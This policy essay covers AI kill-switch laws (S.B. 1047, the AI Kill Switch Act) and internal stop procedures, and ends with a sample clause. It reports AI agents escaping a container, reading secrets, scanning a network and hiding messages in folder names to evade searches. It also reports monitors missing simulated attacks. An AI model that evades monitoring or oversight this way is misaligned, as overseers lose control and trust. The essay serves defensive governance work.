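S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown before they began training a covered model, broadly one that cost more than $100 million to train. They would also have had to describe in advance the conditions for using that ability. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have needed a way to cut off the machines a customer was using, which would have helped if a developer could not or would not act.

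Governor Gavin Newsom objected that S.B. 1047 regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. Two years later, his order of 18 September 2026 led to an expert panel's November report, which proposed giving state officials a power that went further than the bill.

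#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up that built an equally powerful model but earned $400 million from it would fall outside the bill, as would a group that gave its model away for academic use. The secretary would have to update these definitions every year, so officials could close such gaps, though perhaps only after an incident exposed them.

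Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Because the secretary only has to consider these, the final rules might include the drastic measures and omit the mild ones.

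Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Under the bill's narrower text, the secretary may act only after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a covered incident has already occurred. The response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

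The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators find the cause. It would also have to warn affected users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would check that it had done so, and the secretary would report the order to Congress. These duties go well beyond anything in the June letter as Anthropic described it.

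The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. But the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for lifting it. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days, and a court could easily take longer to rule.

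Fines reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the higher fine is about 15 times its daily income from the system. A company that earned $100 million a day ($36.5 billion a year) would take in five times the maximum fine and might find it cheaper to disobey. The attorney general could then ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take longer than an emergency allows.

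The bill would probably not have authorised the order against Anthropic. Researchers had found a way to misuse Fable 5, but nobody had shown that the model pursued a goal of its own, resisted a shutdown or caused damage on the scale the bill requires. The government might argue that the jailbreak made the model behave in ways its developer had not intended. But the incident would also have to fall outside "structured testing", and Amazon's researchers appear to have been testing the model.

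The bill would not have removed the export-control power either, because it leaves export law unchanged. Officials who could not meet the bill's conditions could send another letter. To prevent a repeat of June, Congress would have to state that the new procedure was the only way to order such a stop.

According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants the bill passed before it lapses at the end of the current Congress in early January 2027. House Democrats, who will control the next House, elected him caucus chair on 18 November, so he will be well placed to reintroduce it there. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas do not obviously include shutdowns, but a company could argue that a state requirement to demonstrate its kill switch amounted to an audit. In November,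 one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors outlined a change that would preserve stricter state laws.

### Should a switch be mandatory?

Much of the case for a legal duty is that binding every large developer would remove part of the competitive disadvantage of stopping alone, which Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said that most labs can already shut down their systems, supports making kill switches mandatory. His support suggests that the duty would be manageable for a large lab, though a company that already has a switch gives up little by endorsing a law that requires one.

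Lieu argues for the second idea, the government's own power, by saying that officials need "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. The June order is good evidence for this. Officials believed a model was dangerous but had no suitable law, so they used an unsuitable one, and neither the company nor the public knew what standard the company had to meet.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, makes the main argument against a mandate in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects a legal minimum to become "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would do only what the law required, when they might otherwise have competed on safety.

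A company could meet the requirement on paper by showing officials that it can cut off its main model, even if it has no list of the model's other versions. OpenAI had roughly this problem in July. The bill would make this more likely because it requires companies to be able to stop a model but does not itself require them to rehearse doing so.

The argument is weaker as a reason to have no rule at all. It assumes that companies already compete on how well they can stop their systems, but customers cannot compare switches whose test results nobody publishes. A minimum also helps most with companies that would otherwise do less than it requires. Requiring independent drills and publishing the results would answer Thierer's objection better than having no rule, because a careful company could then show that it exceeded the minimum.

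Thierer also doubts that the government could use such a law fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The July breach supports him, since OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it. An official in Washington would have known even less. In June the government got two models withdrawn within hours, but only because it already knew which company to call. A government power to order a stop is therefore a poor substitute for a company's own emergency stop. It is more useful when a company knows about the danger and refuses to act, the case the California panel had in mind.

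#### Could officials misuse the power?

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever anyone reports a vulnerability. Because all software has flaws, such a power would let the government act against almost any company.

The choice of target in June made this worry more serious. Anthropic was already in court with the administration in a separate dispute over its blacklisting by the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, points out that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before its release and then disabled it within a day of a corporate complaint. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility, since a trusted company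 had reported a real bypass. But without a published standard or findings, outsiders had little way to tell whether the order was an honest safety decision or a vindictive one.

Supporters of a statute can reply that officials stopped a model in June without a kill-switch law, so refusing to pass one does not prevent abuse. A good statute would make abuse harder by requiring stated evidence and an outside review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took this position days before the order, arguing that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

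The AI Kill Switch Act only partly meets that standard. It limits the secretary to defined incidents and requires a report to Congress. However, the secretary both makes the finding and hears the first appeal, and no independent expert has to agree that the incident happened. The definition of an incident is also so broad that an official who disliked a company could probably find something in its logs that qualified. It would help if orders expired within days, because the government would then have to justify the order again or let the model return.

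#### The cost to everyone else

Legion said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. The claim is hard to assess because the model had been available for only three days before the order. Any harm may have resulted as much from Legion's choice to rely on a brand-new product as from the order. Stopping an established model for longer could do far more damage, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

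The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider the disruption of critical infrastructure only when writing the general rules. When ordering a stop, the secretary must match the response to the incident but does not have to weigh how the stop would affect hospitals or power companies. S.B. 1047 was better on this point, because it required developers to consider such disruption when they carried out a shutdown. Congress could copy that provision without weakening the emergency power, because officials could still decide that the danger outweighed the disruption.

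Reason also argues more broadly that heavy safety regulation can stifle an industry, citing American commercial drones. The comparison fits a licensing system better than a kill switch, because drone companies faced years of approvals before they could operate, while a developer under this bill could release a model without prior approval. The compliance costs would also fall on companies that earn at least $500 million a year from their systems.

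President Trump opposes mandatory restrictions of this kind, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. His administration is still willing to stop a model, as Anthropic found in June. While Congress and the president disagree about a dedicated law, federal officials who want to stop a model can use export controls, informal requests and any older powers they can adapt.

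## Must the escalation steps come before the stop?

An engineer may decide, or be ordered, to stop a system when she is only partway through the escalation steps. Few policies specify what she should do about the remaining steps. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies, and none fully explains how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when the system may run again.

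The remaining steps can usually wait until people have stopped the system. They can then use those steps to decide how long the stop should last and who may lift it. But stopping first is expensive when most alarms are false, and it can be dangerous when the system controls equipment, so a policy needs limits and a few exceptions.

### How a ladder and a stop can conflict

If a policy lists five steps and also requires a stop "in an emergency", a cautious reader may assume the stop comes after the fifth step. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, says potential AI safety incidents are "triaged, investigated, escalated, and remediated as appropriate". It also lets response teams contain an incident if necessary, without requiring them to finish investigating first. But someone new to night duty could easily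 read the four verbs as a sequence and put off containment until the investigation is finished, and investigating an incident's cause, scope and impact can take weeks.

One event can also fall under two procedures. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. When it discovered in July that agents had taken over its software-download service, it had both a compromised server and misbehaving models. A security team would normally want to repair the server and return it to use, while a team worried about the models would want to keep the agents off until it knew what they were trying to do. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests. It hasn't specified which plan its responders followed, but it concedes in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

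Two authorities may give conflicting instructions that are both reasonable. For example, a company's head of security might tell an engineer to disconnect an agent that a criminal has hijacked, while the police ask her to leave it connected so that they can trace the criminal.

A mild step can make a later stop harder. When OpenAI's responders rebuilt the download service in early July, they kept the evidence, blocked the routes agents had used and restricted the requests agents could make. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board on the rebuilt service, this time writing their messages in folder names, where a search of file contents would have missed them. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the restrictions caused this change, but a partial restriction gives a capable agent a reason and time to find another route. Staff can lose access too, because slowing down an agent's account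 may also slow any commands they send through it.

Finally, if an escalation ladder needs approval at each step, the system can keep running because an approver is asleep. When OpenAI published its technical report, it was still working on software to end a test if paged staff did not respond.

### When to climb the ladder first

Escalation ladders work well when harm is slow and reversible and a stop would be disruptive. If a bank's customer-service model starts to misquote overdraft fees, staff can correct the answers, then block questions about fees, then withdraw the model if it keeps making mistakes. A day of errors would cost the bank some refunds, but an immediate shutdown would leave thousands of customers without help. Each step also shows staff whether they need to take the next one.

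Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, uses the June order against Anthropic to argue for graduated measures. He writes that officials had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". With milder powers, officials might have ordered Anthropic to restrict some cybersecurity requests and left everyone else's access alone.

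That is a good reason to have milder measures available, but not to make officials try them in order. Anadolu Agency describes the bill as allowing officials to limit access or computing power before resorting to a suspension or full shutdown. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires only that the response be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy, so officials could begin with a shutdown if the danger were immediate enough.

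China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, which Zhang and colleagues describe, sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Responders can use the severity level to choose their first measure. A company that wants a proportionate response can do the same and reserve step-by-step escalation for cases where staff have time to see whether each step works.

### When to stop first and escalate afterwards

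Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government-run AGI project puts senior review after the halt, while OpenAI's rule for severe alerts allows a short check before the pause. The table compares the two.

| | Hastings-Woodhouse's plan | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order the stop | Any member of the technical staff, through a point of contact | The safety, security and research teams, after an alert |
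| Review before the stop | None | Up to 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false |
| First review afterwards | A written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams, possibly within the hour | The rule sets no deadline |
| Senior review | The board and a senior government official, within several more hours, if the threat is credible | The rule sets no deadline |
| Who decides on a restart | The board, if nobody has resolved the concern at a lower level | The rule names nobody |

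Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether a halt continues if a senior person fails to answer, so a drafter who borrows her sequence has to decide. Longer halts need increasingly senior approval, which could mean that an unapproved halt ends. But she also wants the technical team to present a safety case to the board before training resumes, which could equally mean that the halt continues.

OpenAI's rule applies to its monitoring system's highest-priority alerts, which signal a likely violation of a critical security boundary. In its August post, the company said it expects the teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is a false positive. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

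OpenAI's monitoring system has its own escalation steps. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces, and send suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. But once an alert reaches people, they must find a reason to let the activity continue, whereas an ordinary escalation process would require a reason to stop it.

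The rule's weak point is the term "false positive", which can be read in two ways. On 27 June, the monitoring tool correctly reported that agents were scanning OpenAI's network, and the on-call staff still advised against a stop. If an alert is false only when the activity did not happen, the rule would have required a pause that day. If an alert is also false when the activity was real but looks harmless, the staff could have made the same mistake within the 30 minutes. A clause should let staff continue only if the activity did not happen or somebody had approved it in advance. Nobody had approved a scan of the research network, so the test would have stopped under this clause.

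OpenAI had already used a version of this design before the rule existed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff trying a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A ladder based on known failures would have helped little, because nobody had graded these. Pausing early also caused little disruption, because only some of the company's own staff were using the model. Stopping first works best in cases like this one, where people don't yet know how serious the problem is and few people depend on the system.

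### When to stop automatically

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". An agent can copy a password and use it within seconds, so even an alert person may react too late. In a letter of 2 September 2026, the company told two House Democrats that its engineers were building automated shutdowns, The Next Web (2026) reported. At that time, people still decided whether to pause. OpenAI's goal, also quoted by Axios, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Its Control Room can now carry out a stop that a monitor has ordered.

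In an older model, from Toyota, the machine stops first and a person then decides what to do about the fault. Workers can pull a cord, but the company also designs its equipment to stop by itself and call attention to a problem when it detects one. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites this principle, known as *jidoka*.

An automatic stop is suitable when the signal is clear, the harm would happen quickly and the scope is narrow. For example, if an agent in a test contacts a forbidden server, software can end that agent's session within a second. If the signal was wrong, the company loses one test result.

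An automatic stop can act only on what its monitor detects. In a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, Anthropic described 40 simulated attacks it had designed to test its monitoring. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. It caught the other 12 in only some trials. An automatic stop connected to this monitor would never have fired for the 20 attacks it always missed. Newer monitors may do better. People who wait for alerts from the same monitor would miss the same attacks, so the result doesn't favour human approval over automation, but it does support letting employees stop a system even if no monitor has raised an alarm.

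Automatic pauses can also have side effects. OpenAI's account of a service outage describes a circuit breaker that had paused some of the scheduling for its computing capacity. The company attributes the outage, which lasted about 30 minutes and affected several models, to an interaction between automated systems that allocate this capacity. The circuit breaker was meant to protect infrastructure, not to stop a misbehaving agent, but an automatic safety stop could set off similar reactions in the systems around it. Engineers should therefore test how those systems respond before connecting a monitor to a kill switch.

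### What four approvals cost

In an invented example, a company requires four approvals before anyone may stop an agent. The shift leader takes 30 minutes, the team's manager 30, the head of security 60 and a vice-president 120, so the agent stops 240 minutes after the alarm. Under a default pause, it would stop after 30 minutes unless somebody had shown that the alarm was false.

Suppose the agent has caused $10,000 of damage by minute 30. The cost of waiting depends on how the damage grows.

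| How the damage grows | Total at minute 30 | Total at minute 240 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily | $10,000 | $80,000 | 240 ÷ 30 = 8 times |
| Doubling every 30 minutes | $10,000 | $1.28 million | 2⁷ = 128 times |

At least half of the damage occurs during the wait for the last approval, the vice-president's. Without that step, the agent would stop at minute 120, when the damage would total $40,000 if it grew steadily or $80,000 if it kept doubling. Waiting for the approval raises those totals to $80,000 and $1.28 million.

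Real harm can increase suddenly. After the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the next event in OpenAI's timeline came at minute 160, when agents read the 956 secrets. At minute 236, agents gained full control of a machine underneath the container meant to confine them. A ladder with the four invented approvals would have stopped them at minute 240. OpenAI's responders began stopping the test at minute 334, three minutes after the agents had solved one of its challenges. A pause at minute 30 would have come before all of these events, although nobody knew then how serious the alert was.

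Investigators may also have lost some evidence because of the delay. According to the timeline, software containers and storage volumes that the agents had created were deleted at minute 308. OpenAI does not say whether the agents deleted them. If they did, a faster stop would have preserved the containers and volumes.

#### The price of false alarms

Default pauses look much worse if most alarms are false. Suppose 99 in every 100 alarms are false, and the four reviewers still need until minute 240 to clear each one. The default pause then keeps 99 harmless agents idle for 3.5 hours each, or 346.5 hours in total, while the ladder would have left them all running.

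The company can compare this cost with the benefit. Let D be the damage that a dangerous agent does by minute 30, and let c be the cost of stopping one agent for an hour. Stopping the one dangerous agent at minute 30 instead of minute 240 saves 7D if the damage grows steadily, because the total would otherwise reach 8D. If the damage doubles every 30 minutes, it saves 127D. The default pause is worthwhile when:

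- 7D > 346.5c, or D > 49.5c, for steady damage
- 127D > 346.5c, or D > about 2.7c, for doubling damage

If an idle hour costs $100 and the damage grows steadily, the default pause pays for itself when a dangerous agent does more than $4,950 of damage in its first half hour. If the damage keeps doubling instead, the threshold is $273. A company that doesn't know how fast the damage would grow should not assume steady growth just because the first half hour looked mild.

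It can also reduce the time lost to false alarms. If every alarm stops a shared group of 50 agents, the 99 false alarms waste 17,325 agent-hours. Stopping only the agent that raised the alarm reduces this to 346.5, provided the danger has not spread to its neighbours.

Faster checks also reduce the time lost to false alarms. If responders clear 80 of the 99 false alarms in the first 30 minutes, as OpenAI's rule allows, only 19 lead to a pause, and the time lost falls to 66.5 hours. If a reviewer then clears each of those 19 within another half hour, it falls to 9.5 hours. Responding this quickly takes practice. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the US State Department runs regular exercises for CRITIC, its system for urgent intelligence, in which staff try to deliver a simulated warning in under ten minutes. A lab could rehearse reaching its reviewers in the same way.

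### Where to begin, and which instruction to follow

Staff should be able to start at any step of the escalation ladder. OpenAI is planning something similar for reinforcement learning, where the severity of a misalignment problem will determine whether the company contains it immediately, corrects it during the run or corrects it before the next one. Staff would contain a serious problem without first trying to correct it.

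Given this freedom, a frightened employee may go straight to the top step and shut down a whole service over one odd log entry. The clause should therefore limit her to the smallest scope that she thinks will contain the danger.

Drafters should also separate milder responses from preparations for a stop. An engineer can skip a manager's approval or an attempt to slow the agent down, but if the agent runs a waterworks, she should first hand the pumps to a conventional controller. The policy should include a short list of the preparations that must come before a stop. Saving the logs belongs on the list if it takes a few seconds. If it takes 20 minutes, staff can pause the agent with its memory intact and save the logs afterwards. Reporting to a regulator doesn't belong on the list, since the law allows hours or days for it.

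When two instructions conflict, staff should follow the stricter one until a named person has reviewed them. An agent stopped by mistake can usually resume an hour later, but nobody can recall a file that an agent has published. On 5 July, this rule would have let OpenAI repair its server but keep the tests off until somebody had examined the agents' behaviour. In the hijacking example, the engineer would disconnect the agent. The police might then lose their trace, so the named reviewer has to be reachable within minutes.

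The rule doesn't work when neither instruction is clearly stricter. One manager may want to cut an agent's network access while another wants to revoke its credentials. Staff can usually do both, but they should check that the first action won't prevent the second. For example, if they need the network to reach the server that revokes credentials, they should revoke the credentials first. A policy can specify in advance how to handle common combinations.

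#### Orders from outside

The same problem arises when the order to stop comes from outside the developer. Suppose a developer has responded to an incident by limiting an agent's request rate, and a regulator with the legal power to do so then orders the developer to suspend the agent. Once the developer has verified the order, it should suspend the agent and contest the order afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act would work this way, because an order would stay in force while a company sought reconsideration.

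If the developer has already suspended the agent and the regulator then orders only a restriction, the developer shouldn't have to switch it back on. Otherwise, officials who know less about the system could undo a stop that the developer still considers necessary.

Giving priority to outside orders causes harm when an order is too broad. The June order, for example, also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems. An internal policy can't prevent that, although it can require staff to tell the authority immediately about any harm the stop is causing. The rule also doesn't settle what to do when two governments give incompatible orders, such as one to delete a model's weights and another to preserve them as evidence. The company's lawyers would have to resolve that, but staff can stop the model in the meantime.

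### Who may tighten or relax the response

Anyone should be able to raise the level of response, but only named senior people should be able to lower it. Junior staff may see a danger first, and the people who want to resume a run are often those whose work has stopped. If two engineers disagree, the higher level applies until a senior person lowers it, so they don't need to settle the argument before they act.

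Senior managers may be under the greatest pressure to meet a launch date, so even if they can lower the level, they must not be able to skip the restart checks. The policy should name deputies, because otherwise a harmless service could stay offline all day while one manager is on a flight.

"Anyone" should include employees and approved monitoring software, but not the agents under supervision. An agent that could trigger stops might use them to disable another agent that was checking its work, or raise so many false alarms that reviewers ignored them. Agents can still report problems, as long as a person or a separate program decides what to do about them.

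### What should happen when nobody answers

If nobody responds to a severe alarm, software should pause the system. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed applying a similar principle to hardware. Under its plan, as Axios describes it, an AI chip would need a valid authorisation to run.

If an unanswered alert triggers an automatic pause, a fault in the alert system could also trigger one, and an attacker could shut down a service by blocking the messages. Alerting a deputy as well as the duty officer reduces accidental stops. If each misses one alert in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in a hundred. But a network failure could cut off both at once, so the automatic pause should normally cover only the agent or run that caused the alarm.

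A provisional stop needs a deadline for ratification, because otherwise one employee's suspicion could keep a system offline indefinitely. But the deadline creates a conflict with the rule on silence. If a stop lapses when nobody ratifies it in time, a dangerous agent can restart because the reviewer was asleep.

If nobody ratifies a stop by the deadline, what happens next should depend on why the system stopped. If an agent disabled its monitor or reached a forbidden network, silence should count as ratification and the stop should continue. These events are precise enough that mistaken stops should be rare. If the stop followed a vaguer suspicion, it can lapse into restricted operation, where the agent might read files and draft answers but have no network access or permission to change anything. The agent would regain its other permissions only after the restart checks, and the company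 would get some use from the system in the meantime.

This compromise fails if even restricted operation is dangerous. A model can manipulate the people who read its answers without network access, so suspected manipulation should be on the list of events for which the stop stays in place if reviewers don't respond. The compromise also fails if reviewers regularly miss their deadlines, because the company would then be running a growing number of restricted agents that nobody had examined. Reporting the number of missed deadlines within the company would make this problem visible.

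### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

All these rules assume that a stopped system is safer than a running one. Where that is false, the rules can do serious harm. An employee allowed to start at any escalation step could cut off an agent that controls a chemical plant. If the stricter instruction prevails, an order to cut the power would override an order to cool the reactor first. A missed alert could halt the pumps in a waterworks at night, when nobody is there to take over.

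The company should list such systems in advance and write a shutdown sequence for each that ends in a safe state. Any order to stop a listed system would then start its sequence. The employee would still need no approval, and the only delay would come from the equipment. The sequence should transfer control away from the agent as early as possible. If cooling a reactor takes 20 minutes but a conventional controller can take over within 30 seconds, the agent should lose its access after 30 seconds.

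An order from outside the company should work the same way. Anadolu Agency reports that, under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer would have to act "as soon as practicable", which seems to leave room for a controlled shutdown. The company should start the sequence at once and tell the authority how long it will take, so that officials don't mistake a careful stop for a refusal.

Some systems could be dangerous both to stop and to leave running. If a hostile agent controls a plant and no conventional controller can replace it, no rule about the order of steps will give staff a good option. The operator has to prevent this by not connecting the agent until a working fallback exists.

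### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an example for a company that runs AI agents. The times and job titles are invented, and a company would need to adjust them to its own systems.

> 1. Any employee may stop an agent, a training run or a model immediately, without trying a milder measure first. The employee chooses the smallest scope likely to contain the danger.
> 2. Monitoring software stops an agent immediately if the agent disables a monitor or reaches a forbidden network.
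> 3. After any other severe alert, the duty officer pauses the activity within 30 minutes, unless the alert was false or somebody had approved the activity in advance. If neither the duty officer nor the deputy responds within 10 minutes, the software pauses the activity.
> 4. If instructions conflict, staff follow the stricter one until the head of security or a named deputy decides. Only these two people may relax a measure.
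> 5. The person who orders a stop reports the reason within one hour. The duty officer reports any stop by software. The head of security or the named deputy confirms or lifts the stop within four hours.
> 6. If neither decides in time, a stop under paragraph 2 counts as confirmed. Any other stop lapses into restricted operation, without network access or permission to change records. Full operation resumes only after the restart checks.
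> 7. A verified and lawful order from a public authority overrides any milder measure the company has chosen, but does not require the company to relax a stricter one.
> 8. For each system listed in the annex, "stop" means starting its written shutdown sequence immediately. This paragraph takes priority over all the others.
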